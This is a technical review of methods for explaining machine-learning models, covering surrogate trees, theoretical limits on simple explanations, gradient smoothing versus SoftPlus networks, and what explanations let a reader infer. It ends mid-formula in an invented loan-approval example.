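A global surrogate is meant to approximate a model on all the inputs it will receive. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a network's outputs.

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and running the network on them. It always expands the leaf where the tree has the most room to improve, which is the one where tree and network disagree on the largest share of all inputs. Its questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question, and they stopped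 each tree at 15 questions.

TREPAN's trees were compared with the original networks and with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. Agreement is the share of test cases on which TREPAN's tree and the network gave the same answer.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
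| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A team could therefore discard the network and use the extracted tree, which would be its own explanation. These results are old and come from small networks and greedily built trees, so they don't show that an extracted tree would beat a modern optimised one.

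The trees were less impressive as explanations of the network. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in 14.3 per cent of cases, while the network was wrong in only 9.4 per cent. TREPAN also drew each feature separately when generating inputs, which ignores correlations between features, so some of its queries may have tested the network on combinations that never occur.

Researchers have since proposed many other surrogates, and none is best for every task. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for explaining random forests in *Interpreting Random Forests*, using 11 simulations and 67 datasets. For numerical outcomes, a tree with a linear formula in each leaf was the best general choice for matching the forest's predictions. For classification, a method that extracts rules from the forest's own trees did best overall. Another method picks the tree in the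 forest that differs least from the others on average. In the classification simulations, this tree came closest to using the same variables as the forest.

Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching a model's predictions is not enough, because a surrogate can match them using different variables. Rudin identified this weakness in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. To learn which variables a model uses, a team should compare the surrogate's variables with the model's, as well as their outputs. This requires access to the model's internals or tests that alter one variable at a time.

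Forests and boosted trees can have an exact surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns any such ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. Finding this "born-again" tree is NP-hard, and it may be far too large to read.

### Rules that match every recorded case

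In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) require the surrogate to match the model exactly on a smaller set of inputs, those for which someone has recorded the model's answer. They borrow this standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe. When a new case breaks the agreement, the CoBoT algorithm repairs the surrogate.

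The example is a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. For each case, CoBoT runs LIME and keeps up to three features with the highest positive scores. For each set of features, it maintains boxes, which are rules of the form "if length is between these values and weight is between those, the class is this". If a new case falls outside every box, CoBoT tries to stretch a box of the right class and makes a new one if it can't. If the case falls in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves the box and redistributes its contents. If two cases match on all the chosen features but have different classes, CoBoT allows one more feature and starts again.

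After 4,177 cases, the surrogate consisted of 20 boxes spread over 16 sets of features. Only 187 cases, or 4.5 per cent, had required a repair. CoBoT checks each case before incorporating it, so this repair rate is measured on new inputs, including the early cases, when there were hardly any boxes.

The result is limited because placing a new case requires both its LIME scores and the network's own answer. With 20 boxes in 16 sets, at least 12 of the sets contain a single box. Every recorded case in such a set has the same class, so the box's boundaries don't separate classes, and the cases are sorted only by which features LIME chose. LIME computed those scores for the class that the network had predicted. The boxes therefore compactly record the network's past answers but can't be used to predict its next answer without running it. Müller and colleagues present the surrogate as a proof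 of concept, intended mainly as a record for auditors and other users.

### When a shallow tree is possible

If a tree of depth four doesn't match a model closely enough, a team can use a deeper tree. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out how the depth needed can grow as the permitted error shrinks. The model being approximated is a yes/no classifier c, and each question in the tree comes from a simple set H with a finite VC dimension. The error is the probability that the tree and c disagree on an input drawn from a distribution P.

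They proved that exactly one of three things is true of any pair of c and H:

- **No approximation.** For some distribution, no finite tree gets below a certain error.
- **Approximation without a depth limit.** Some finite tree achieves any error above zero on any distribution, but no formula based on the error alone can limit the depth for all distributions.
- **Constant depth.** There is a number κ such that trees of depth κ or less achieve any error above zero on any distribution.

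Their examples use a ball, which is a disk in two dimensions. The classifier outputs "yes" inside the disk, and each question in the tree tests which side of a straight line the input is on. With only vertical lines, no tree can distinguish a point in the disk from a point outside it directly above, so approximation fails. A tree that can use any line can trace the edge of the disk arbitrarily closely, given enough questions. But if the inputs are concentrated closer and closer to the edge, the tree needs more and more questions.

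The depth becomes constant if no inputs fall within some margin around the disk. A polygon can pass through that margin and separate the two classes perfectly, however the remaining inputs are distributed.

Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two cases, such as a depth that grows slowly as the error shrinks. The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than guessing, with an error of at most ½ − γ on every distribution. If they can, a majority vote of a fixed number of such trees gives the right answer, and stacking those trees on top of one another produces a single tree of constant depth. If they can't, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth don't reach this error, and a mixture of these distributions is a counterexample to any proposed formula for the depth.

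A constant depth need not be small. For a disk of radius 1 with a margin of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides, and with a margin of 0.0001 it needs 223. A tree that first locates the right sector of the disk can get by with about six or nine questions on each path, but the whole tree must still include every side. In higher dimensions, the constant depends on the dimension as well as the margin. A related bound by Bressan and colleagues, which also covers sets H of infinite VC dimension, limits the depth to

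(d / 2γ²) × log(1 / 2ε)

where d is now the depth of the trees that beat guessing and ε is the permitted error. With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this allows a depth in the hundreds.

Conversely, a model without any depth limit may still have a good short surrogate in practice, because the theorem covers every possible distribution and a project usually involves only one. If inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 4 centred on the disk, an octagon drawn around the disk misclassifies only about 1.1 per cent of them. The theorem also concerns only whether a tree exists, and Bressan and colleagues do not address how hard it is to find.

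### The complexity gap

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to give a limit that applies to explanations of any form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant.

Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns an explanation g that is simpler than the model by more than a constant c:

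if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

If f and g agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler, so f and g must differ on at least one input.

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler surrogate disagrees with the model on at least one input, and the disagreement may be both rare and irrelevant. For example, a credit model might follow a three-question tree for every real applicant but return a million memorised random yes-or-no answers for records with negative ages. The model's Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits. The tree alone is far simpler and differs from the model on about half of those impossible records, but it explains the model perfectly for real applicants.

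A function's Kolmogorov complexity also differs from how hard the function is for people to understand. A short program can scramble a number so thoroughly that nobody could predict the output by hand. Even the shortest description of a telephone directory is long, yet anyone can look up a name in it. Rao leaves measures that better reflect human understanding to future work.

A large network does not necessarily have a high K(f), because K depends on the function and not on the number of weights. A network with a billion weights might compute a function that can be written in one line, and the theorem would then allow an exact one-line explanation. Nobody can check this in general, because no algorithm can compute K for every function.

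### Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem

From these results, Rao derives a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which holds that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit model complexity, accept non-negligible error, or give up on understandable explanations.

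Rao's argument depends on the error becoming substantial as models grow too complex for people to understand, but the bound it uses is only the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one. For a model that outputs any real number, such as a probability, that difference can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound is zero. For a yes/no model, the bound means only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input. The bound doesn't grow with K(f) in either case. Rao has shown that a much simpler explanation can't be exact everywhere, but not that its error must be large enough to matter.

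This weakens Rao's criticism of existing law. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires "sufficient transparency" for high-risk systems, may conflict with the demand for accuracy. But an explanation can be sufficient for its users without matching the model on every possible input.

Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed step. Rao advises regulators who limit both the complexity of an explanation and its error to state both limits and check that they can be met together, since for some models that may be impossible. Rao also recommends setting separate limits for each purpose, using the inputs relevant to it. For example, an auditor might require a tree with at most 15 questions to match a credit model's output for 95 per cent of last year's applicants, and a lender could check whether such a tree exists by trying to fit one.

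## Smoothing gradients after training or smoothing the network itself

Studies of readable designs, penalties and surrogates mostly measure drawbacks in different units, so it is hard to tell whether simplifying before or after training has greater drawbacks. Gradient pictures of image classifiers are an exception. A team can smooth the picture after training by averaging, or build the network from smoother parts so that the picture needs no averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues scored both options on the same scale.

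### Why the gradients of ReLU networks look grainy

For many networks, a picture of the gradient for a photograph of a dog looks more like television static, with the dog only faintly visible.

Much of the grain comes from ReLU, the function that most image networks have traditionally applied in each neuron. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. A network of these neurons computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at a crease, where some neuron switches on or off. In a deep network, two images that look identical to a person may lie on different pieces. As *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes, the gradient can then change erratically between them even though the network classifies both the same way.

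Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to a photograph can make the explanation for a dog look like the explanation for a cat. They tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the network's classification never changed.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) behaves similarly. Moving x from 3.204 to 3.267 raises the output by only about 0.06 but changes the slope from −4 to 6.

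### Frequency and the power spectrum

A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. Almost any curve or picture can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which can be calculated with the Fourier transform. In a picture, low-frequency waves form broad patches of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form edges and grain. The power spectrum lists the squared height of the wave at each frequency. Its high-frequency end is called the tail, and a grainy picture has a heavy tail.

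Taking the slope of a function makes its fast waves more prominent. The slope of a sin(ωx) is aω cos(ωx), so a wave of frequency ω becomes ω times taller, as the ripple did.

Two kinds of frequency are easy to confuse here. The first is the frequency of the ripple, which is how rapidly the network's output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes. The second is how rapidly the gradient picture alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. A viewer sees only the second, and connecting it to the first requires a theory.

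### Averaging as a filter

SmoothGrad, which amounts to fitting a linear surrogate, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation (or width) σ. The average of cos(ω(x + ξ)) is cos(ωx) times the average of cos(ωξ), because the remaining term cancels by symmetry. For Gaussian noise, the average of cos(ωξ) is exp(−ω²σ²/2). Taking the gradient and then averaging therefore multiplies the height of a wave by

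ω × exp(−ω²σ²/2)

The factor ω strengthens fast waves and the exponential weakens them. Their product is largest at ω = 1/σ, so SmoothGrad mainly shows waves near that frequency. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, the averaging as a low-pass filter, and the two together as a band-pass filter.

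For the ripple function, the smoothed slope is 1 + 5 exp(−1250σ²) cos(50x). The explanation gap is the mean squared difference between the smoothed and original slopes. The last column of the table gives the prediction error introduced by the alternative, replacing f with the smoothed function, assuming the ripple is real.

| Noise width σ | Swing of the slope | Slope at x = 3.204 | Explanation gap if f stays in use | Prediction error if the smoothed function replaces f |
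|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.41 | −3.4 | 0.17 | 0.00007 |
| 0.02 | 3.03 | −2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 11.4 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | near 0 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 0.005 |

Raising the noise width σ from 0.02 to 0.05 removes most of the ripple from the explanation and makes the gap six times as large. The gap is smaller than the variance of the gradients within a neighbourhood, which averages 7.9 at σ = 0.02, because the gap compares slopes at the same x, while the variance measures how well a single slope describes the whole neighbourhood.

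The noise level can also change which feature ranks as most important. Suppose a model computes 0.1 sin(50a) + 2b. At a = 0, the plain gradient is 5 for a and 2 for b. Smoothing with σ = 0.02 gives 3.03 and 2, so a still ranks first, but σ = 0.05 gives 0.22 and 2, which puts b far above a. Both rankings are correct for their noise level, but a reader who sees only one would not know the other exists. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends noise of 5 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, averaged over about 50 copies. Within that range, the frequency that SmoothGrad favours varies fourfold.

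Someone who can choose the noise level after seeing the pictures may pick the one whose picture looks most convincing. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour suggest two rules to prevent this. The first is to choose the noise level whose filter best matches the classifier's spectrum. The second, SpectralLens, is to average over all noise levels in a range. They weight the levels equally for simplicity, which is still a choice, but the same one for every picture.

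They also recommend squaring the gradients before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel. Squaring has a larger effect than you would expect from their analysis. For the ripple function with σ = 0.1, the average squared slope is 13.5 at every x, with 1 coming from the line and 12.5 from the ripple. Their formula treats the averaged square as the output of a band-pass filter too. Such a filter would have removed almost all of the ripple, so the formula cannot hold in general. Averaging the squares preserves the strength of a fast wave but loses its direction and position.

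More noise makes explanations steadier. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that if a model's output never exceeds F in size, the smoothed gradient changes between inputs at a rate of at most 2F/σ², where σ is the width of the noise. Doubling σ cuts this limit to a quarter. But steadiness has to be weighed against faithfulness, because an explanation that was the same for every input would be perfectly steady and give no information about the model.

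### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the complexity of a gradient picture by its expected frequency. They replace each pixel's value with its rank, so that only the order of the values matters, and compute the power spectrum across the width and height of the picture. They average the spectrum over all directions to get a power S(ω) for each frequency, and then calculate

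EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

If 80 per cent of a picture's power were at 10 waves across its width and 20 per cent at 100, its expected frequency would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Removing the power at 100 waves would lower it to 10.

They write the explanation gap between a model f and its surrogate f̃ as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the training inputs. Most explanation methods never construct f̃ explicitly, so the researchers use a proxy, the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the explanation e:

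ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|

To justify the proxy, they first express the gap in terms of frequencies, as proportional to the integral of ω² times the squared difference between the two functions' components at frequency ω. The factor ω² gives differences at high frequencies the most weight, and smoothing removes mainly high frequencies. The gap should therefore depend mostly on how much of the high-frequency tail a method removes, and the expected frequency falls as that tail shrinks.

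SmoothGrad, however, doesn't need a proxy. Its output is exactly the gradient of the noise-averaged model, so anyone can subtract it from the plain gradient and sum the squared differences. The proxy is more useful for methods whose output isn't the gradient of any known function.

### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

To smooth the network itself, Mehrpanah and colleagues replace ReLU with

SoftPlus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

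which rounds off the corner at zero. Its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), climbs gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a distance of 4.4/β, which is 0.44 for β = 10 and 4.9 for β = 0.9. As β grows, SoftPlus approaches ReLU.

For a single neuron, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus is the same as averaging gradients over noisy inputs. ReLU's slope at z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative, so after adding noise to z, the average slope is the probability that the noisy value is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian of width 1.7/β, this probability is exactly the slope of SoftPlus. Dombrowski and colleagues proved the result in 2019 for networks with one layer. In deeper networks the two methods are not identical, but the researchers found that they produced similar-looking pictures.

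A team can therefore use SoftPlus in two ways. Dombrowski and colleagues used it as a post-hoc filter, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus in a trained network only to compute the explanation, with β around 1. This needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies. The SoftPlus network is a surrogate, and it might predict badly because its weights were trained with ReLU.

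The ante-hoc alternative is to train the network with SoftPlus and keep using it after training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* to make explanations harder to manipulate. They proved a limit on how fast the network's gradient can change. Lowering β lowers this limit, because the slope of SoftPlus changes at a rate of at most β/4.

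That limit also depends on the network's weights. Multiplying a neuron's input by k gives SoftPlus the same shape as multiplying β by k, apart from the height. A neuron with β = 0.9 and weights 100 times larger therefore has a corner as sharp as one with β = 90. SoftPlus alone doesn't exclude functions almost as sharp as a ReLU network's. It makes them harder to reach, much as a regulariser does, but excluding them also requires a limit on the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues combined SoftPlus with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with a penalty on the rate at which the gradient changes. Explanations were most stable with all three.

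Using the noise-averaged model to make predictions is another way to avoid a mismatch. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) cites randomised smoothing, a method by Cohen and colleagues that uses noise to turn any classifier into a smoother one. If a team used the average output over noisy copies of the input as its prediction, SmoothGrad would give that model's exact gradient. Every prediction would then require many passes through the network, and accuracy might fall if the network hadn't been trained to handle noisy images.

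### The two routes on one scale

For their main experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet). They used Imagenette at two image sizes and count each size as a separate dataset, which makes four in total. Within each dataset, they varied only β between networks and repeated the training from ten random starting points.

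They also stopped training once a network reached 60 per cent accuracy on Imagenette, 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 or 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. ReLU networks usually learn faster, so without these caps the comparison would have mixed the effect of smoothness with that of better training. On all four datasets, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose with β on average, though individual networks varied considerably.

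The table gives the expected frequency for seven explanation methods, with the proxy for the explanation gap in brackets. Each figure is an average over 1,000 images, in scaled units that are useful only for comparison. The ImageNet columns come from two pretrained networks: ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer that uses the smooth function GELU.

| Explanation method | Imagenette, ReLU | Imagenette, SoftPlus with β = 0.9 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 |
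|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
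| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | undefined |

On Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the ReLU network from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Training with SoftPlus instead lowers it to 0.202, and the plain gradient of the SoftPlus network has no gap. Adding SmoothGrad to the SoftPlus network changes the expected frequency by only 0.005 because there is little left to smooth.

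Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. It takes the feature maps of a late layer, each a coarse grid showing where the network detected some pattern, and weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds up the maps, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In ResNet-50 the grid is usually 7 by 7, so 49 numbers cover about 50,000 pixels. Enlarging so small a grid produces a smooth picture whatever the network computes, so the picture's low expected frequency is due more to the enlargement than to the network.

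The ImageNet columns are useful for comparing post-hoc methods, but they don't test the ante-hoc route, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B16 differ in much more than their activation functions. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette that differed only in this respect. Contrary to their prediction, the expected frequency was higher with the smoother GELU (0.248) than with ReLU (0.239). They suggest that transformers may not fit the assumptions of their theory. Their other tests, on convolutional networks, were more consistent. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values between layers, made the tail much heavier, but ReLU networks had heavier tails than SoftPlus networks with or without it.

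### Problems with the scores

When a method lowers the expected frequency, the proxy gap is by definition the size of the reduction, so the two scores add up to the plain gradient's score. For the Imagenette ReLU network, SmoothGrad gives 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390, guided backpropagation 0.300 + 0.090 = 0.390 and Grad-CAM 0.293 + 0.097 = 0.390. No smoothing method could achieve a lower total, and a picture of random blobs with an expected frequency of 0.286 would score the same as SmoothGrad. The complexity and faithfulness scores can therefore vary independently only across different networks.

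The proxy can also miss a large gap, because it compares only summaries of the two pictures. Shifting or rotating a picture leaves the score unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also means that an explanation that highlighted the grass would score as well as one that highlighted the dog if the pattern were the same. In the ripple function, shifting the wave in the slope by half a wavelength gives 1 − 5 cos(50x). The spectrum is identical, so the proxy is zero, but the actual gap is 50, four times the gap of the straight line.

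Integrated gradients may be an example in the table, since its gap is only 0.007 on the Imagenette ReLU network even though it measures something quite different from the local slope. Guided backpropagation scores zero on the SoftPlus network, but probably only because it changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, and a network without ReLUs may leave it nothing to change.

The plain gradient has zero gap by definition, because there is no surrogate. It is exactly right about infinitely small changes to the input. In the ripple function at x = 3.204, the plain gradient is −4, but raising x by 1 raises the output by about 1.03. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives a slope of 1, which is nearly right for that step, although its gap is 12.5. An explanation with a larger gap may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to know the effect of a visible change to a photograph.

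The theory that connects the two kinds of frequency also rests on strong assumptions. It treats the trained network as a kernel method, a standard approximation for extremely wide networks. A kernel method predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and the training examples. The proof replaces the network's kernel with a simpler one, considers a single training image and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar values. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption rules out sharp edges, which most photographs contain. The experiments on convolutional networks therefore provide better evidence than the theorem does that smoother activations give smoother pictures.

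### The cost in accuracy

Neither score includes accuracy, and the caps hide any difference in it, since all the Imagenette networks stopped training at 60 per cent accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), networks with lower β reached lower accuracy, and the link between β and the tail became less clear. Their conference poster lists the "corresponding accuracy drop" as part of the ante-hoc route. SoftPlus thus seems to avoid a loss of faithfulness but reduce accuracy instead, as one would expect of an ante-hoc restriction.

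Earlier results suggest that the loss is avoidable. In 2022, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured their curvature, or how fast the gradient changes relative to its own size.

| Network | Accuracy | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.42% | 271 |
| SoftPlus with weight decay | 77.44% | 70 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.30% | 70 |
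| Low-curvature network with a gradient penalty | 77.29% | 25 |

The differences in accuracy are within the variation between runs, while curvature fell by about three quarters or more. Low curvature means the gradient changes little between similar images. Neighbouring pixels can still have very different gradients, so a picture of the gradient is not guaranteed to be smooth, and these networks might not have a low expected frequency.

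Part of the accuracy loss at low β may come from difficulties in training. SoftPlus outputs ln(2)/β at z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0. If n layers simply pass this value on, it grows to ln(n + 1)/β, which for five layers is 2.0 with β = 0.9 and 17.9 with β = 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues subtract ln(2)/β from SoftPlus so that an input of zero gives an output of zero. Their version approaches a straight line as β shrinks, instead of growing without limit. They also learn β for each layer during training, with a penalty on large values, and limit how much each layer can magnify its input. Their training took about 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 100 for a standard network. The accuracy of an uncentred SoftPlus network is therefore not necessarily the best that a smooth network can achieve.

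In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) put the filter inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur the feature maps, mix them and add the result to the unblurred originals. They combine this with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause mistakes.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
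|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. Adding the blur made almost no difference on the two sets of small pictures but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on Imagenette. Bhusal and colleagues did not report networks with the blur alone, so we can't tell from the table how blurring affects an ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network reached 96.3 per cent, so the networks capped at 60 per cent were far below normal performance.

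In exchange, the plain gradients of the blurred networks did somewhat better in a test that removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the predictions worsen. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette, from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST. Unlike the zero gap, these gains were not guaranteed, although the scores also depend on how sensitive each network is to missing pixels. The ordinary networks remained slightly better on all three datasets when the test measured how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the network's output.

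Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient pictures for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network had produced each one. The students rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the picture gave enough information to understand the decision. Their ratings averaged 2.08 for ordinary networks and 3.33 for blurred ones. Their trust in the classification was also higher for the blurred networks, averaging 3.14 compared with 2.02, although those networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on these datasets.

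## What an explanation tells a reader who cannot see the model

The students rated whether they felt informed by a gradient picture, but their ratings don't measure what they could correctly infer from it about the network. This difference matters most to people who never see the model, such as a loan applicant who receives a decision and a short explanation. Applicants can't compute an explanation gap. They can only use what the lender told them to infer what the model would do with other inputs, such as their own record after paying off a debt.

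### Explanations as restrictions

Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as a restriction on what the model might be. The reader starts with a class F of possible functions, which represents background knowledge. It might be every decision tree of depth three or, for someone who knows very little, every continuous function. The prediction at x₀ narrows F to one set, and the explanation narrows it further:

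F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the explanation of f at x₀ is also correct

The explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, but a useless explanation can pass this test. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a tree of depth three on continuous features, and the explanation is the gradient. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so the gradient is almost always zero, and the reader learns only that no threshold passes exactly through x₀. This excludes some trees, but shifting an excluded tree's threshold very slightly gives a permitted tree with the same outputs on any random sample.

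Günther and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, which uses n other inputs drawn at random. The explanation is informative if, for every sufficiently large n, there is a positive probability that some function in F_predict gives outputs on those inputs that no function in F_explain can reproduce. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the output patterns that the reader thought possible on the sample.

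An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still uninformative. For example, one that merely repeats the prediction rules out no further models. How much an explanation tells readers also depends on what they already know. A reader who knows a linear model's prediction can work out the whole model from its gradient, but the gradient adds nothing for someone who already knew the coefficients.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

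The theorems cover gradients, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets, such as "income above £30,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of inputs meeting those conditions that the model puts in the same class as the original input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
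| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with limited slope | A function whose slope and curvature are both limited |
| SHAP values | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | A tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
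| The closest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for gradients constructs a function that the reader can't rule out. It starts with any differentiable function g that matches f's prediction at x₀, and any finite sample of other inputs. It then chooses a ball around x₀ that contains none of the sample, keeps g outside the ball, replaces g with f in a smaller ball inside, and joins the two smoothly. The new function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on the whole sample.

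Limiting the curvature prevents this, because the slope can then change only gradually, so its value at x₀ restricts the outputs nearby. A limit on the slope would still allow a small, rapid ripple that changes the slope at x₀ while barely changing the outputs.

A deep tree can evade SHAP values, even though they depend on more of the model, namely its average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely shares no exact value with x₀. The tree can then have a tiny box around each sampled input, with any output, and one more box elsewhere to restore the average, which leaves the SHAP values at x₀ unchanged. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large enough sample can require all of them and leave none for restoring the average.

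This proof doesn't cover the yes/no answers and whole-number ages in a typical loan record, because applicants often share the same values. A reader may therefore learn more from SHAP values about a model of such data than the theorem suggests.

An anchor with 95 per cent precision fails for a reason similar to SHAP's. A deep tree can put all the sampled exceptions in small areas that together make up no more than 5 per cent of the anchor's region. A counterfactual adds only one point that the function must fit, and a flexible function can fit both that point and the sample.

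Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, provided that imperfect anchors don't overlap, so collecting more explanations doesn't help either. This seems to cast doubt on the common practice of averaging the sizes of SHAP values over a dataset and discarding features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give a separate reason for doubt by constructing a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout the data. The data lie on a ring, but SHAP also evaluates the function off the ring, where the function's outputs can be chosen to hide the dependence.

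Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the values. A small average then does imply that the feature has little effect on the model's output over the shuffled data. This result is compatible with the negative theorem, which counts only functions that a finite set of explanations rules out with certainty.

### An illustration: how far an approval extends

In this invented example, a model gives an applicant a score of 0.6, and any positive score means approval. Distances between records use suitably scaled features. "Slope" means the score's slope in the steepest direction, and "curvature" means how much that slope can change per unit of distance. The table gives the distance within which the applicant can be certain of approval.

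| Limits on the model | Slope reported at the applicant's record | Approval is certain within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 |
| Slope at most 1 | None | 0.6 |
| Slope at most 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Slope at most 1, curvature at most 0.5 | None | 0.6 |
| Slope at most 1, curvature at most 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Slope at most 1, curvature at most 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

If the slope never exceeds 1, the score can't fall by 0.6 in less than a distance of 0.6. Reporting a slope of 0.2 doesn't extend this distance, because the slope could rise to 1 immediately beyond the applicant's record. With the curvature limit as well, the score at distance d is at least

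0.6 − 0.2d − 0.25d²

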